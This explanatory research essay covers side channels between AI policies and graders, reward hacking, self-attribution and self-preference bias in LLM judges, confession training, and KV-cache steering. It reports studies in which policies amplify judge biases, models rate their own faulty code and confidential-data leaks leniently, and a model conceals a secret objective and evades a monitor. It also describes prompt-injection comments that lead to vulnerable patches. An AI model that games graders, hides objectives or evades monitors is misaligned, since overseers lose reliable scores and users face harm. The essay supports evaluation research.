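# Keeping a grader's score independent of the policy that produced the work

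## What does a grader receive, and what else can reach it?

In machine learning, a *grader* is anything that scores an AI system's work. It may be a test suite, a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer), a language model with a marking scheme, or a person. The AI system is the *policy*, and the work it submits, such as an answer, a file or a patch to a program, is the *artifact*. Developers use the scores to measure how good a policy is and to train it. Both uses assume that the score reflects the artifact, but the policy can also influence its score in other ways, called *side channels*. These can arise when the grader shares a conversation with the policy, runs on the same computer, or is the same model.

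The training method at issue is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from many scored attempts at a task. Barber and Denain describe how developers do this, drawing on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The policy receives a task, for instance a software repository with a bug and an instruction to fix it. It works in an environment, which consists of the files, programs and simulated applications that its actions affect. A grader then scores the artifact it hands in. For the bug, the grader runs the tests and checks that they pass. For open-ended work, an *LLM judge*, a language model acting as the grader, compares the artifact with a rubric. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The interviewees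 consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important quality of a training task. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked."

### What the policy holds and what it hands over

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text that are often words or parts of words. Its *context* is the sequence of tokens available to it at a given moment, consisting of instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, tool results and its own output so far. As the model processes the context, each layer of the network produces *activations*, long lists of numbers that represent the text and determine the next token. The *KV cache* stores some of these representations so that the model can reuse them for later tokens. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the final answer and that the developer may or may not pass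 on.

A grader normally receives very little of this. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is typical. UK AISI's *Model Grading* says the built-in LLM judge receives the original task, the policy's answer and a criterion, and gets the rest of the conversation only if the developer turns that option on. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a service the company is phasing out, lists somewhat more inputs: the dataset entry, which may include a reference answer, and the policy's output text, structured output, tool calls and audio. Neither list includes activations or a KV cache.

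Other interfaces give the grader more information. A scoring function written for Inspect receives the whole state of the task, although the examples in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* use only the original question and the final output. Prime Intellect's *API Reference* documents a library for building training environments, in which a reward function can take the state of the environment as well as the prompt, the response and the correct answer. A grader of a long task may need this access to know what happened along the way. If the developer names no grader in Inspect, the model under evaluation grades its own answer, though in a separate request.

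*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can also save money by asking for a rating as a follow-up question in the conversation where the work took place, because the rating can reuse the KV cache. The grader then uses representations that the policy computed while it wrote the artifact.

### Two conditions for a separate score

Write *X* for the task, including any rubric, tests or reference answer that belong to it, and *A* for the artifact. Let *H* be the policy's internal state: the activations, cache and private reasoning that it holds but does not hand in. Let *E* be the surrounding environment, which covers the shared conversation, the files and the machine, and let *S* be the score. The first separation condition is then

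*S* ⊥ (*H*, *E*) | *X*, *A*

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". For anyone who already knows the task and the artifact, further knowledge of *H* or *E* gives no help in predicting the score. The condition leaves *H* and *E* free to shape the artifact, as they must, because reasoning and tools are how the work gets done. It also tolerates a noisy grader. LLM judges often run with settings that let borderline grades vary from one run to the next, as UK AISI warns, and this does no harm to separation as long as the variation has nothing to do with *H* or *E*.

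Tracing every route to a reward goes back to work on more abstract agents. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) represented the problem with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from an agent's decisions, through the things they affect, to its reward. An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if that variable lies on a directed path from a decision to the reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the agent can use it, because an arrow shows only that one thing *can* depend on another. A designer who really removes an arrow therefore closes that channel however capable the policy is, but has to measure the effect of any channel left open.

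Even if the first condition holds perfectly, the score can still be wrong, because the artifact itself can contain something that influences the grader but has nothing to do with the work's merit. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed when the policy began to submit only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge kept rewarding them even though it had a reference answer to compare them with, and the failure needed no side channel. An artifact can also contain instructions to the grader, or a pattern that affects only a closely related model.

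A second necessary condition is therefore that the score depend only on the features of the artifact that the task calls for. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) uses a precise version of this condition called counterfactual invariance. Let *T*(*z*) be the prompt and response as they would have been if some irrelevant attribute, such as length, had taken the value *z*. A reward model *r* is invariant to that attribute if *r*(*T*(*z*)) = *r*(*T*(*z*′)) for every pair of values *z* and *z*′. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) requires the reward to be statistically independent of all "non-causal" factors in the response, including length and flattery. The paper's reward model splits its representation of a response into two parts and computes the reward from only one.

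The statistical version is easier to work with, but it is a different requirement. Under the assumptions of *Beyond Reward Hacking*, invariance implies independence, but not the reverse. And where longer answers are better on average, even a perfectly fair score will correlate with length. Both versions also need someone to decide which features are relevant to the task, since politeness matters in a letter of condolence but not in a proof.

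A simple sum shows how the conditions fit together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model an LLM judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. With one more term for side channels, this becomes

*S* = *q*(*X*, *A*) + *b*(*A*) + *l*(*H*, *E*) + *ε*

Here *q* is the merit of the work, *b* the grader's unwarranted response to something in the artifact, *l* the leak from outside the artifact, and *ε* the noise. The first condition removes *l*, and the second removes *b*. A real grader's score may not be a simple sum of these terms, but the sum is enough to classify the channels.

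| Channel | Where the influence comes from | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation that policy and grader share | Environment | First |
| Activations, KV cache, or a steering vector (a direction added to activations to push behaviour one way) | Internal state | First |
| Token boundaries | The policy's own split of the text into tokens | First if the artifact is the text, second if it is the token sequence |
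| Signals that only a related model picks up | Artifact | Second |
| The policy's reasoning, when the grader sees it | Internal state | First, unless the task asks for the reasoning |
| Files, tests and processes on a shared machine | Environment | First |
| Persuasion or instructions that reach a grader in a *clean context*, a fresh session with only the task, the criteria and the artifact | Artifact | Second |

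Some of these entries depend on how the task defines the artifact. If a coding task defines it as a patch, a test file the policy also altered belongs to the environment, and its effect on the score breaks the first condition. If the artifact is the whole repository as the policy left it, the altered file is part of the work, and the grader has to recognise it as something the task did not call for. Developers need to decide what counts as the artifact before they can measure anything.

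### The fixed-artifact comparison

The first condition can be tested directly by keeping the artifact identical, changing something outside it, and checking whether the score changes. In an example with made-up numbers, a policy writes a patch during a conversation, and the developer asks there for a rating and gets 7 out of 10. The developer then copies the unchanged patch into a fresh session with the same task and rubric, and the same model gives it 4 out of 10. In the sum above, *q* and *b* are the same both times and cancel, so the 3-point difference comes from outside the artifact.

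That conclusion requires many patches or many repetitions, because one pair of ratings could differ by chance. The task also has to be the same in both sessions. If the user explained halfway through the conversation that speed mattered more than readability, and the fresh session lacks this remark, the judge is applying different criteria in each session. The comparison also doesn't establish that 4 is the right mark, since the patch might deserve 6. A judge that favors long patches will overrate this one equally in both sessions, so the comparison won't reveal that bias.

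Khullar and colleagues used this design to study self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to judge work more favourably when the conversation implies that the model produced it. For each artifact *i*, they computed Δ(*i*) = *r*_self(*i*) − *r*_base(*i*), with ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The baseline rating comes from a new context in which the artifact appears in the user's message. The self rating comes from a conversation in which the artifact appears as the model's own output, either in an earlier turn or in the same turn as the rating. Varying the wording of the baseline prompt changed the results only slightly, which makes it less likely that the prompt's wording caused the gap.

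The second condition has no equally simple test, because the experimenter must change one irrelevant feature of the artifact and nothing else. Wang and colleagues give the example of a response of length 100, for which it is very hard to produce the counterfactual response of length 50. Copying a patch is trivial by comparison, though even a copy can differ from the original, because text passed from one session to another may keep every character and still be split into different tokens.

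### Reward hacking and the effect of training

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as Δ = *r*\* − *r̃*, where *r*\* is the true objective and *r̃* is the proxy reward used in training. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that maximise *r̃* while *r*\* gets worse. Other definitions are slightly looser. The one that accompanies the formula splitting a judge's score into quality, bias and noise requires only that the bias term keeps growing while true quality stays the same.

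A side channel is one of several means of reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues reserve the term *reward tampering* for improper influence on the reward process, either on the function that computes the reward or on the information that reaches it. They exclude gaming a badly chosen function. The survey by Wang and colleagues classifies reward hacking by what it exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator's blind spots, or the environment. Only the last class, which includes rewriting tests and altering logs, clearly breaks the first separation condition. Some cheating breaks neither condition. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentions that a model might fix a bug by looking up later versions of the same repository. The patch is then correct and the grader is right to score it highly, but the score no longer measures the ability to fix bugs.

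None of these definitions mentions intention, and training does not require any, because an update makes whatever went along with a high score more likely. How much a leak affects training depends on how it is spread over the attempts. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task, and a group with identical scores provides no signal. A leak that lifts every attempt by 3 points would spoil a measurement of the policy but leave such training unchanged. A leak that lifts only some attempts can change training, even if it is small. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that four equally good attempts score 4, 4, 4 and 4.2, and that the extra 0.2 comes from a side channel. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives roughly −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. A leak of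 2 points would give the same four numbers. When the attempts differ in quality, a small leak has much less effect in any one group, though a consistent push can still add up over thousands of updates.

OpenAI found an example of such a push in its own products. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models put goblins and gremlins into their answers, and mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. The habit began with a reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality that happened to favour creature metaphors, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. The company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says GPT-5.5 had started training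 before anyone found the cause.

A feature can spread even if the grader doesn't prefer it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a policy that showed a certain bias in 19.4 percent of its outputs, and the biased outputs tended to be better than the rest. The annotators had no preference for the bias itself, but training on their judgments raised its rate to 100 percent. Picking the best of 16 outputs, without updating the weights, raised the rate from 20 to 60 percent.

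In a controlled experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an output contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of itself. A separate clean score excluded the bonus. In six of eight settings, the policy found the feature and amplified it, starting between steps 68 and 478, while the clean score stalled or fell. The model scored 36.1 on HealthBench after training on health questions with a bonus for self-praise, compared with 47.4 after the same training without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

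A bonus of 0.5 is substantial, since the same experiment counts a clean score above 0.5 as success. But the size of the bonus made little difference in one setting with a format bonus, where the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature took about 140 steps to climb from 20 to 30 percent whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The experimenters attribute this to the difficulty of producing the format, though the rescaling in GRPO may also contribute. When the hacking started depended on how often the feature accompanied good work in the first 60 steps. On the health questions, a feature about as common in successful answers as in failed ones took off at step 68, while one much rarer in successful answers than in failed ones took off only at step 460.

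Adding judges does not necessarily stop a policy from learning to get wrong answers accepted. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a policy that was trained to satisfy three LLM judges at once, none of which had a reference answer. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2 to 73.3 percent, while its true accuracy did not change. A fourth judge, not used in training, accepted 85 percent of the wrong answers, up from 56 percent.

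A hack the policy learns this way may or may not carry over to tasks outside its training set. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that hacks tied to a form carry over, but hacks tied to one particular answer do not. That result concerns errors in an LLM judge's verdicts, so applying it to side channels is a guess. But a conversation format or a shared directory looks the same from one task to the next, which makes it more like a form than an answer.

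## Does a model judge its own work more kindly in the conversation that produced it?

Coding agents often review their own patches before a developer merges them. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their faulty code as more correct, and their risky actions as safer, in the conversation that produced them than in a new one. This self-attribution bias violates the first separation condition.

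Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Grading in a new conversation removes self-attribution bias but not self-preference, because the judge can still respond to something in the text itself, such as a familiar style.

### The same work in three formats

The study tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. It compared the new-context baseline with a same-turn format, in which the model writes and rates the artifact in a single reply, and a previous-turn format, in which the user asks for the rating afterwards.

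The experimenters also varied who had produced the work. *On-policy* work is the judging model's own. *Off-policy* work comes from another model or a person, and the experimenters insert it into the conversation, sometimes where it looks like the judge's own.

The code-correctness experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. It included only issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote a patch and rated its correctness. A judge's accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

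| Format | Where the patch appears | AUROC when GPT-5 rates its own patches |
|---|---|---|
| New context | In the user's message, in a fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | In an earlier turn of the model's own | 0.92 |
| Same turn | In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

GPT-5 put about 1% of pairs of passing and failing patches in the wrong order when it rated them in a new context, and about 11% when it rated them in the same turn. The increase came mainly from ratings rising more for failing patches than for passing ones. In training, this bias would favour the wrong attempt whenever a failing patch was rated above a passing one, though the study didn't train any models on these ratings.

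A second coding dataset tested security. The experimenters planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that encouraged unsafe practices such as insecure shell commands or database queries open to attack. Hiding an instruction in material that a model reads while it works is called *prompt injection*. The experimenters kept only the cases in which the model had followed the comment and produced a vulnerable patch, so a sound reviewer would object to every patch. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch.

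The largest individual shifts came from computer use. In one simulation, a model handled company email under threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 occasionally rated its own disclosures 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 in the conversation where it had made them. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. The figures exclude cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action.

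Khullar and colleagues varied the hidden reasoning budget of Claude Sonnet 4 as it judged insecure code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. One likely reason is that the extra reasoning takes place in the same conversation, so whatever biases the rating can bias the reasoning too. In some cases, the bias weakened with longer reasoning. They suggest this happens because the interaction becomes less on-policy, since the reasoning behind the artifact is no longer in the conversation when the model rates it.

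The tasks are short, the prompts are simple, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The study does not show how large the bias is in an agent that has worked for hours and whose software has compressed the early part of the conversation into a summary.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers usually check a judge by having it rate patches with known outcomes. If another model wrote the patches, the judge can look much better than it will be in use. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 when rating GPT-5's patches in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats.

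That comparison changes the judge as well as the judge's relation to the author, so it is weaker evidence than a grid in which models rated one another's patches. In the grid, the gap between a patch's ratings in a previous turn and in a new context was largest when the judge and author were the same model, and it often vanished otherwise. With prewritten essays, most models judged an essay more harmful when it appeared as their own, and only three of ten judged it less harmful. The average shift ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B.

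Suppose a developer tests a judge on other models' failing patches and finds that their scores average 4 out of 10 in every format (the numbers here are made up). The developer sets the merge threshold at 6. In use, the judge gives its own failing patches a 6.5 in the conversation where it wrote them, so they are merged. The fixed-artifact comparison avoids this mistake only if the judge has just produced the artifact itself.

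Fixed examples don't always miss it. The computer-use experiments included 200 scenarios that no tested model had written, half of them phishing or scam emails, and ratings still shifted when the actions appeared as the judge's own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a large effect with errors that he inserted himself. He placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. His "blind spot" is

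1 − *P*(correct | error in the model's reply) / *P*(correct | error in the user's message)

and it averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without built-in reasoning. On average, then, these models recovered from an error in their own reply only about a third as often as from the same error in the user's message.

Tsui's test measures whether a model corrects an error, not how it rates the work. A model has to interrupt itself unprompted to correct an error in its own reply, but it can correct an error in the user's message as it starts a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of this difference in position. The difference may explain why adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. Tsui attributes the blind spot largely to training data, because the example answers used to train ordinary chat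 models almost never contain a correction. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples that did contain corrections reduced the blind spot by 76 percent.

He also took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Presenting an error as the user's can remove leniency, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, so a new context doesn't guarantee that a model will find its own mistakes.

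### Telling the judge who wrote it

In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, telling a judge who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. They presented the same insecure patches in a new context and told the judge that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. For a given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

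Together with the grid of judges and authors, this suggests that the large shifts in coding occur only when the patch is the model's own work and appears in the model's own turn. A model's own patch in the user's message isn't rated too generously, however it is labeled, and another model's patch in the judge's turn usually isn't either. This also counts against the idea that models simply favor familiar text, since the text is equally familiar in both positions. Khullar and colleagues describe the earlier generation as a commitment that biases later judgment, much as people defend choices they have already made, but they haven't tested that mechanism.

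Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did find an effect of labels. They asked ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to choose 20 story elements from a shared pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The sentences were already written, so a selection contained none of the model's own prose. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

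For each judge, the experimenters formed 40 pairs, each containing one of the judge's own selections and one from another model that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored every selection individually, three times under each of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher under the "your own selection" label. Whether the judge had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, while GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

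The shifts in the two results are similar in size. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7 percent of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5 percent of the range on a 0-to-10 scale. Khullar and colleagues treat a difference of that size as minor because the conversational format moved ratings much further. Chae and colleagues could detect it reliably because they had 4,800 ratings of closely matched work.

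The material also differs. A vulnerable patch contains a definite flaw for the judge to find, while a story's originality is largely a matter of taste, which leaves more room for a label to sway the score. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by only 0.196 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and lowered its feasibility score by 0.116. They haven't tested tasks with a right answer. They also didn't place a selection in the judge's own turn, so their study doesn't measure the larger effect of the conversation. A developer who already grades in a clean context can leave out the author's name with no extra effort.

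### Self-preference after the correction

Early studies of self-preference counted how often a judge voted for its own answer over a rival's. A strong model should do this often, because its answers are often better. Later studies therefore counted a vote for the judge's own answer as bias only when that answer was wrong or inferior. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to tell a good answer to it from a bad one. It will then sometimes vote for its own answer because it is uncertain, and the vote will still be counted as bias.

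Their correction replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model, and leaves the question and the rival answer unchanged. Let *s*(*x*, *o*) be the probability that the judge votes for answer *o* to question *x* over that rival. The corrected self-preference is the average of

*s*(*x*, *o*_self) − *s*(*x*, *o*_other)

over the questions that both models got wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But it gave other models' wrong answers about 42 percent, so only 23.3 points remained as self-preference. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 33.5 percent to −7.6 points, which means that it was slightly more inclined to accept other models' wrong answers than its own.

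Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 51 percent of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, and the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original method measured. Larger Qwen2.5 models still showed a clear bias, even on some tasks with objective answers, and asking judges to reason before voting sometimes increased the bias. The judges were older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the Llama 3 series.

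The story-element experiment had a similar result. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average gap was 0.003 points.

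More recent models writing ordinary prose still rank their own work higher than other models do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the average rank given by the other seven, and the gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric made little difference. Naming the model behind each answer reduced the gap by 0.09 positions, so recognising a name can't be the main cause.

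Shared standards explain these results better than random guessing does. A judge that ranked at random would tend to put every answer near the middle of the list, which would move a strong model's answers down. But Claude Opus 5, whose answers the panel ranked best overall, placed them almost a full position higher than the other judges did. A model whose standards favor thoroughness will write thorough answers and rank thorough answers highly, whichever model wrote them. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether the physicians need thoroughness, and they haven't finished their own review of the answers. Judges similarly favored answers from their own model family, though that comparison includes each model's rankings of its own work.

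Scores and ranks can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a judge favors its own work. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Terra evidently scores strictly overall but still favors its own answers. Ansari and colleagues rely on ranks because a rank doesn't depend on how generously a judge uses the scale.

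### What the policy knows and a fresh grader doesn't

A new context has a cost. The policy has read instructions and tool results that a fresh grader may never see, and it may have skipped a test or taken a shortcut that leaves no mark on the artifact. One way to get at such information is to ask. (Another is to read the policy's cached activations directly.)

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) showed how much a model can reveal after being trained to answer honestly. They gave GPT-4.1 ordinary tasks, such as organising a day trip, along with a secret objective, such as sharing the user's location with an outside email address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When asked afterwards, the untrained model never admitted to the objective.

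The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted the error when the user asked about it, and in the rest it gave a right answer and confirmed it. None of the exchanges involved a secret objective. After this training, the model's answers to a direct question identified hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, up from 0. (F1 combines the share of real cases that are found with the share of reported cases that are real, and its maximum is 1.) Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. The model still pursued the objectives after the training, and evaded a separate LLM monitor as well as before.

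This is a good argument for asking the policy, but a weaker one for grading in a shared context. The secret objective was in the policy's instructions, so a fresh grader given those instructions could have read it too. Li and colleagues also note that the model disclosed what it had been *told* to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

It may be harder for a model to report why it gave a certain answer. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), from the same four researchers as the self-attribution study, examined this by collecting lies from open models and asking the same models to identify them. The models were asked either "Did you lie?" or whether the AI in a transcript had lied. The third-person version did better across model sizes, but the prompts differed in other ways, so the advantage may not come from the change of person alone. For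 instance, the plain first-person version demanded a single letter, while the third-person version allowed an explanation and a score from 1 to 100.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the process that writes a model's explanation may have no access to what caused its choice, which would limit any self-report. In one of their set-ups, a star beside a wrong option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified the choice without mentioning the star. Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem. Detectors improved from an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The training in *Spilling the Beans* carried over much better, perhaps because a secret objective is stated in the conversation and the model can repeat it, while the influence of a star is not. Some of the labels in the lie study are also doubtful, since about a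 quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

OpenAI has tried to make self-reports part of training. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues have the model answer and then write a *confession*, which describes how far the answer complied with the model's instructions and policies and where it fell short. The reward for the confession depends only on how honest the confession is, and it doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it can therefore still receive full reward for the confession.

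Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on hallucination, instruction following, scheming and reward hacking. The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward, and they found some support for this, especially where the misbehaviour was egregious. When the model lied or left out shortcomings in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

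Because the confession and the answer are rewarded separately, the confession can draw on the policy's internal state and the conversation, as intended, without affecting the answer's score. But the confession still follows the policy's own turn, and Khullar and colleagues found that models were too lenient in that format. They tested models without confession training, so their results don't show whether a reward for honesty would remove the leniency.

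A developer can reduce the problem by asking the policy for facts instead of a rating. A grader in a new context can check the answer to "Which tests did you skip?" against the logs, but not the answer to "How good is your patch?" This works well for evaluation and monitoring. In training, however, if an admission lowers the score for the work, the updates favour policies that admit less, a problem that confessions avoid.

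## Can a model's activations, or a steering vector applied to them, reach a later grading step?

When a model rates its own work in the same conversation, it reuses a KV cache that may contain information that is not in the text. Experimenters can alter this cache with steering vectors without changing the text, and doing so sometimes changes the model's later answers.

### How identical text can have different caches

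At each layer, a transformer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The keys and values go into the cache. When the model reaches a new token, it compares that token's query *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of each earlier token *j*, and mixes the earlier values *v*ⱼ accordingly:

output = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *v*ⱼ, with *w*ⱼ proportional to exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the weights *w*ⱼ sum to 1. A later turn therefore uses the stored keys and values rather than the earlier words.

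In ordinary use, the weights and the tokens determine the cache, apart from small rounding differences. The same passage can have different cached states in different settings, as *KVShareArena* (2026), a benchmark for reusing caches, explains. Two models with different weights produce different keys and values for it, even if they share an architecture and a tokenizer. Different preceding text also changes the keys and values, because each token's representation draws on the tokens before it. An answer written after a page of private reasoning therefore has different cached states from the same answer pasted into an empty conversation. A developer who deletes the reasoning but keeps the answer's cached states may keep traces of the reasoning.

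Steering changes the cache without changing either the weights or the text. To make a steering vector, an experimenter runs the model on *N* pairs of prompts, one of which shows a concept or behaviour (*p*⁺) while the other does not (*p*⁻). The vector is the average difference between the activations *h* at a chosen layer:

*s* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(*p*⁺) − *h*(*p*⁻)]

To apply a steering vector *s*, the experimenter replaces the activations *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + *c* · *s*, where *c* sets the strength. A vector for "cats" makes the model bring up cats, and a very large *c* makes it produce garbled text. The layers above compute their keys and values from the altered activations, so the change remains in the key-value cache after the experimenter stops adding the vector.

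Steering can also edit the cache directly. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) let a model process a prompt and then added vectors to the stored keys and values at a single token position. They made the vectors by contrasting examples that included step-by-step reasoning with examples that gave only the answer. After this one edit, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 74.3 to 79.3 percent on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5 to 67.2 percent on school mathematics.

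### Steering the first turn and asking in the second

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model could report a change that existed only in its cache. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote a fixed first turn, consisting of a user message that describes the experiment and a short reply.
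2. They had the model process this turn while they added a steering vector for one concept, such as "death" or "music", to layers 21 to 42. The model wrote nothing during this step.
3. They removed the vector and kept the cache.
4. They added a second user message that asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and began the model's reply with "The answer is".
5. They measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

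The text was the same with and without an injection, so any difference had to come from the cached keys and values. With only an accurate description of the experiment in the prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The experimenters then added a document that explained how earlier states can reach later tokens through the cache and quoted the abstract of a paper on introspection in Claude models. With it, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent.

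The model's final answer showed less of the injection's effect than its intermediate layers did. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a *logit lens*, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word predictions as if that layer were the last. Around layer 60, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100 percent, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

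The model also had to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. Perfect identification would provide log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information, and random guessing would provide none. The highest figure was 1.66 bits, but it came from the best of 24 prompts and from layer 62, not from the final output. The prompt that produced the 39.9 percent result gave 1.05 bits, compared with 0.61 without the explanatory document. Accuracy also varied widely by concept. Under that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.7 percent of the time but also chose it for many other concepts, and it almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

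An injection might simply make the model say "yes" more often. To check, the experimenters asked unrelated questions after the same injections. Answers to plain factual questions, such as whether the Earth is a planet, moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect on answers to the question about injected thoughts. But answers to debatable questions moved by up to 8 points, and answers to questions involving a common misconception, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, answers to the misconception questions moved more than answers to the question about injected thoughts.

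Pearson-Vogel and colleagues treat these shifts as a limit on their claim about introspection, but the shifts also matter for grading. A grader is unsure about a borderline artifact, so a question about its grade may resemble the snake question more than the one about the Earth.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on injected and uninjected trials, was 50.1 percent with the accurate description alone, where guessing would give 50 percent. It rose to 68 percent with a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, and to 84 percent with the same question plus meaningless filler text. Telling the model, falsely, that its weights had changed worked about as well as telling it the truth, which suggests that it can't tell what kind of change took place.

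Smaller experiments on two larger models had mixed results. With the explanatory document, Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6 percent accuracy, compared with 69.6 percent for the 32B model. For Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, largely because the model then answered "yes" on 97 percent of trials without an injection.

### Injected thoughts in Claude models

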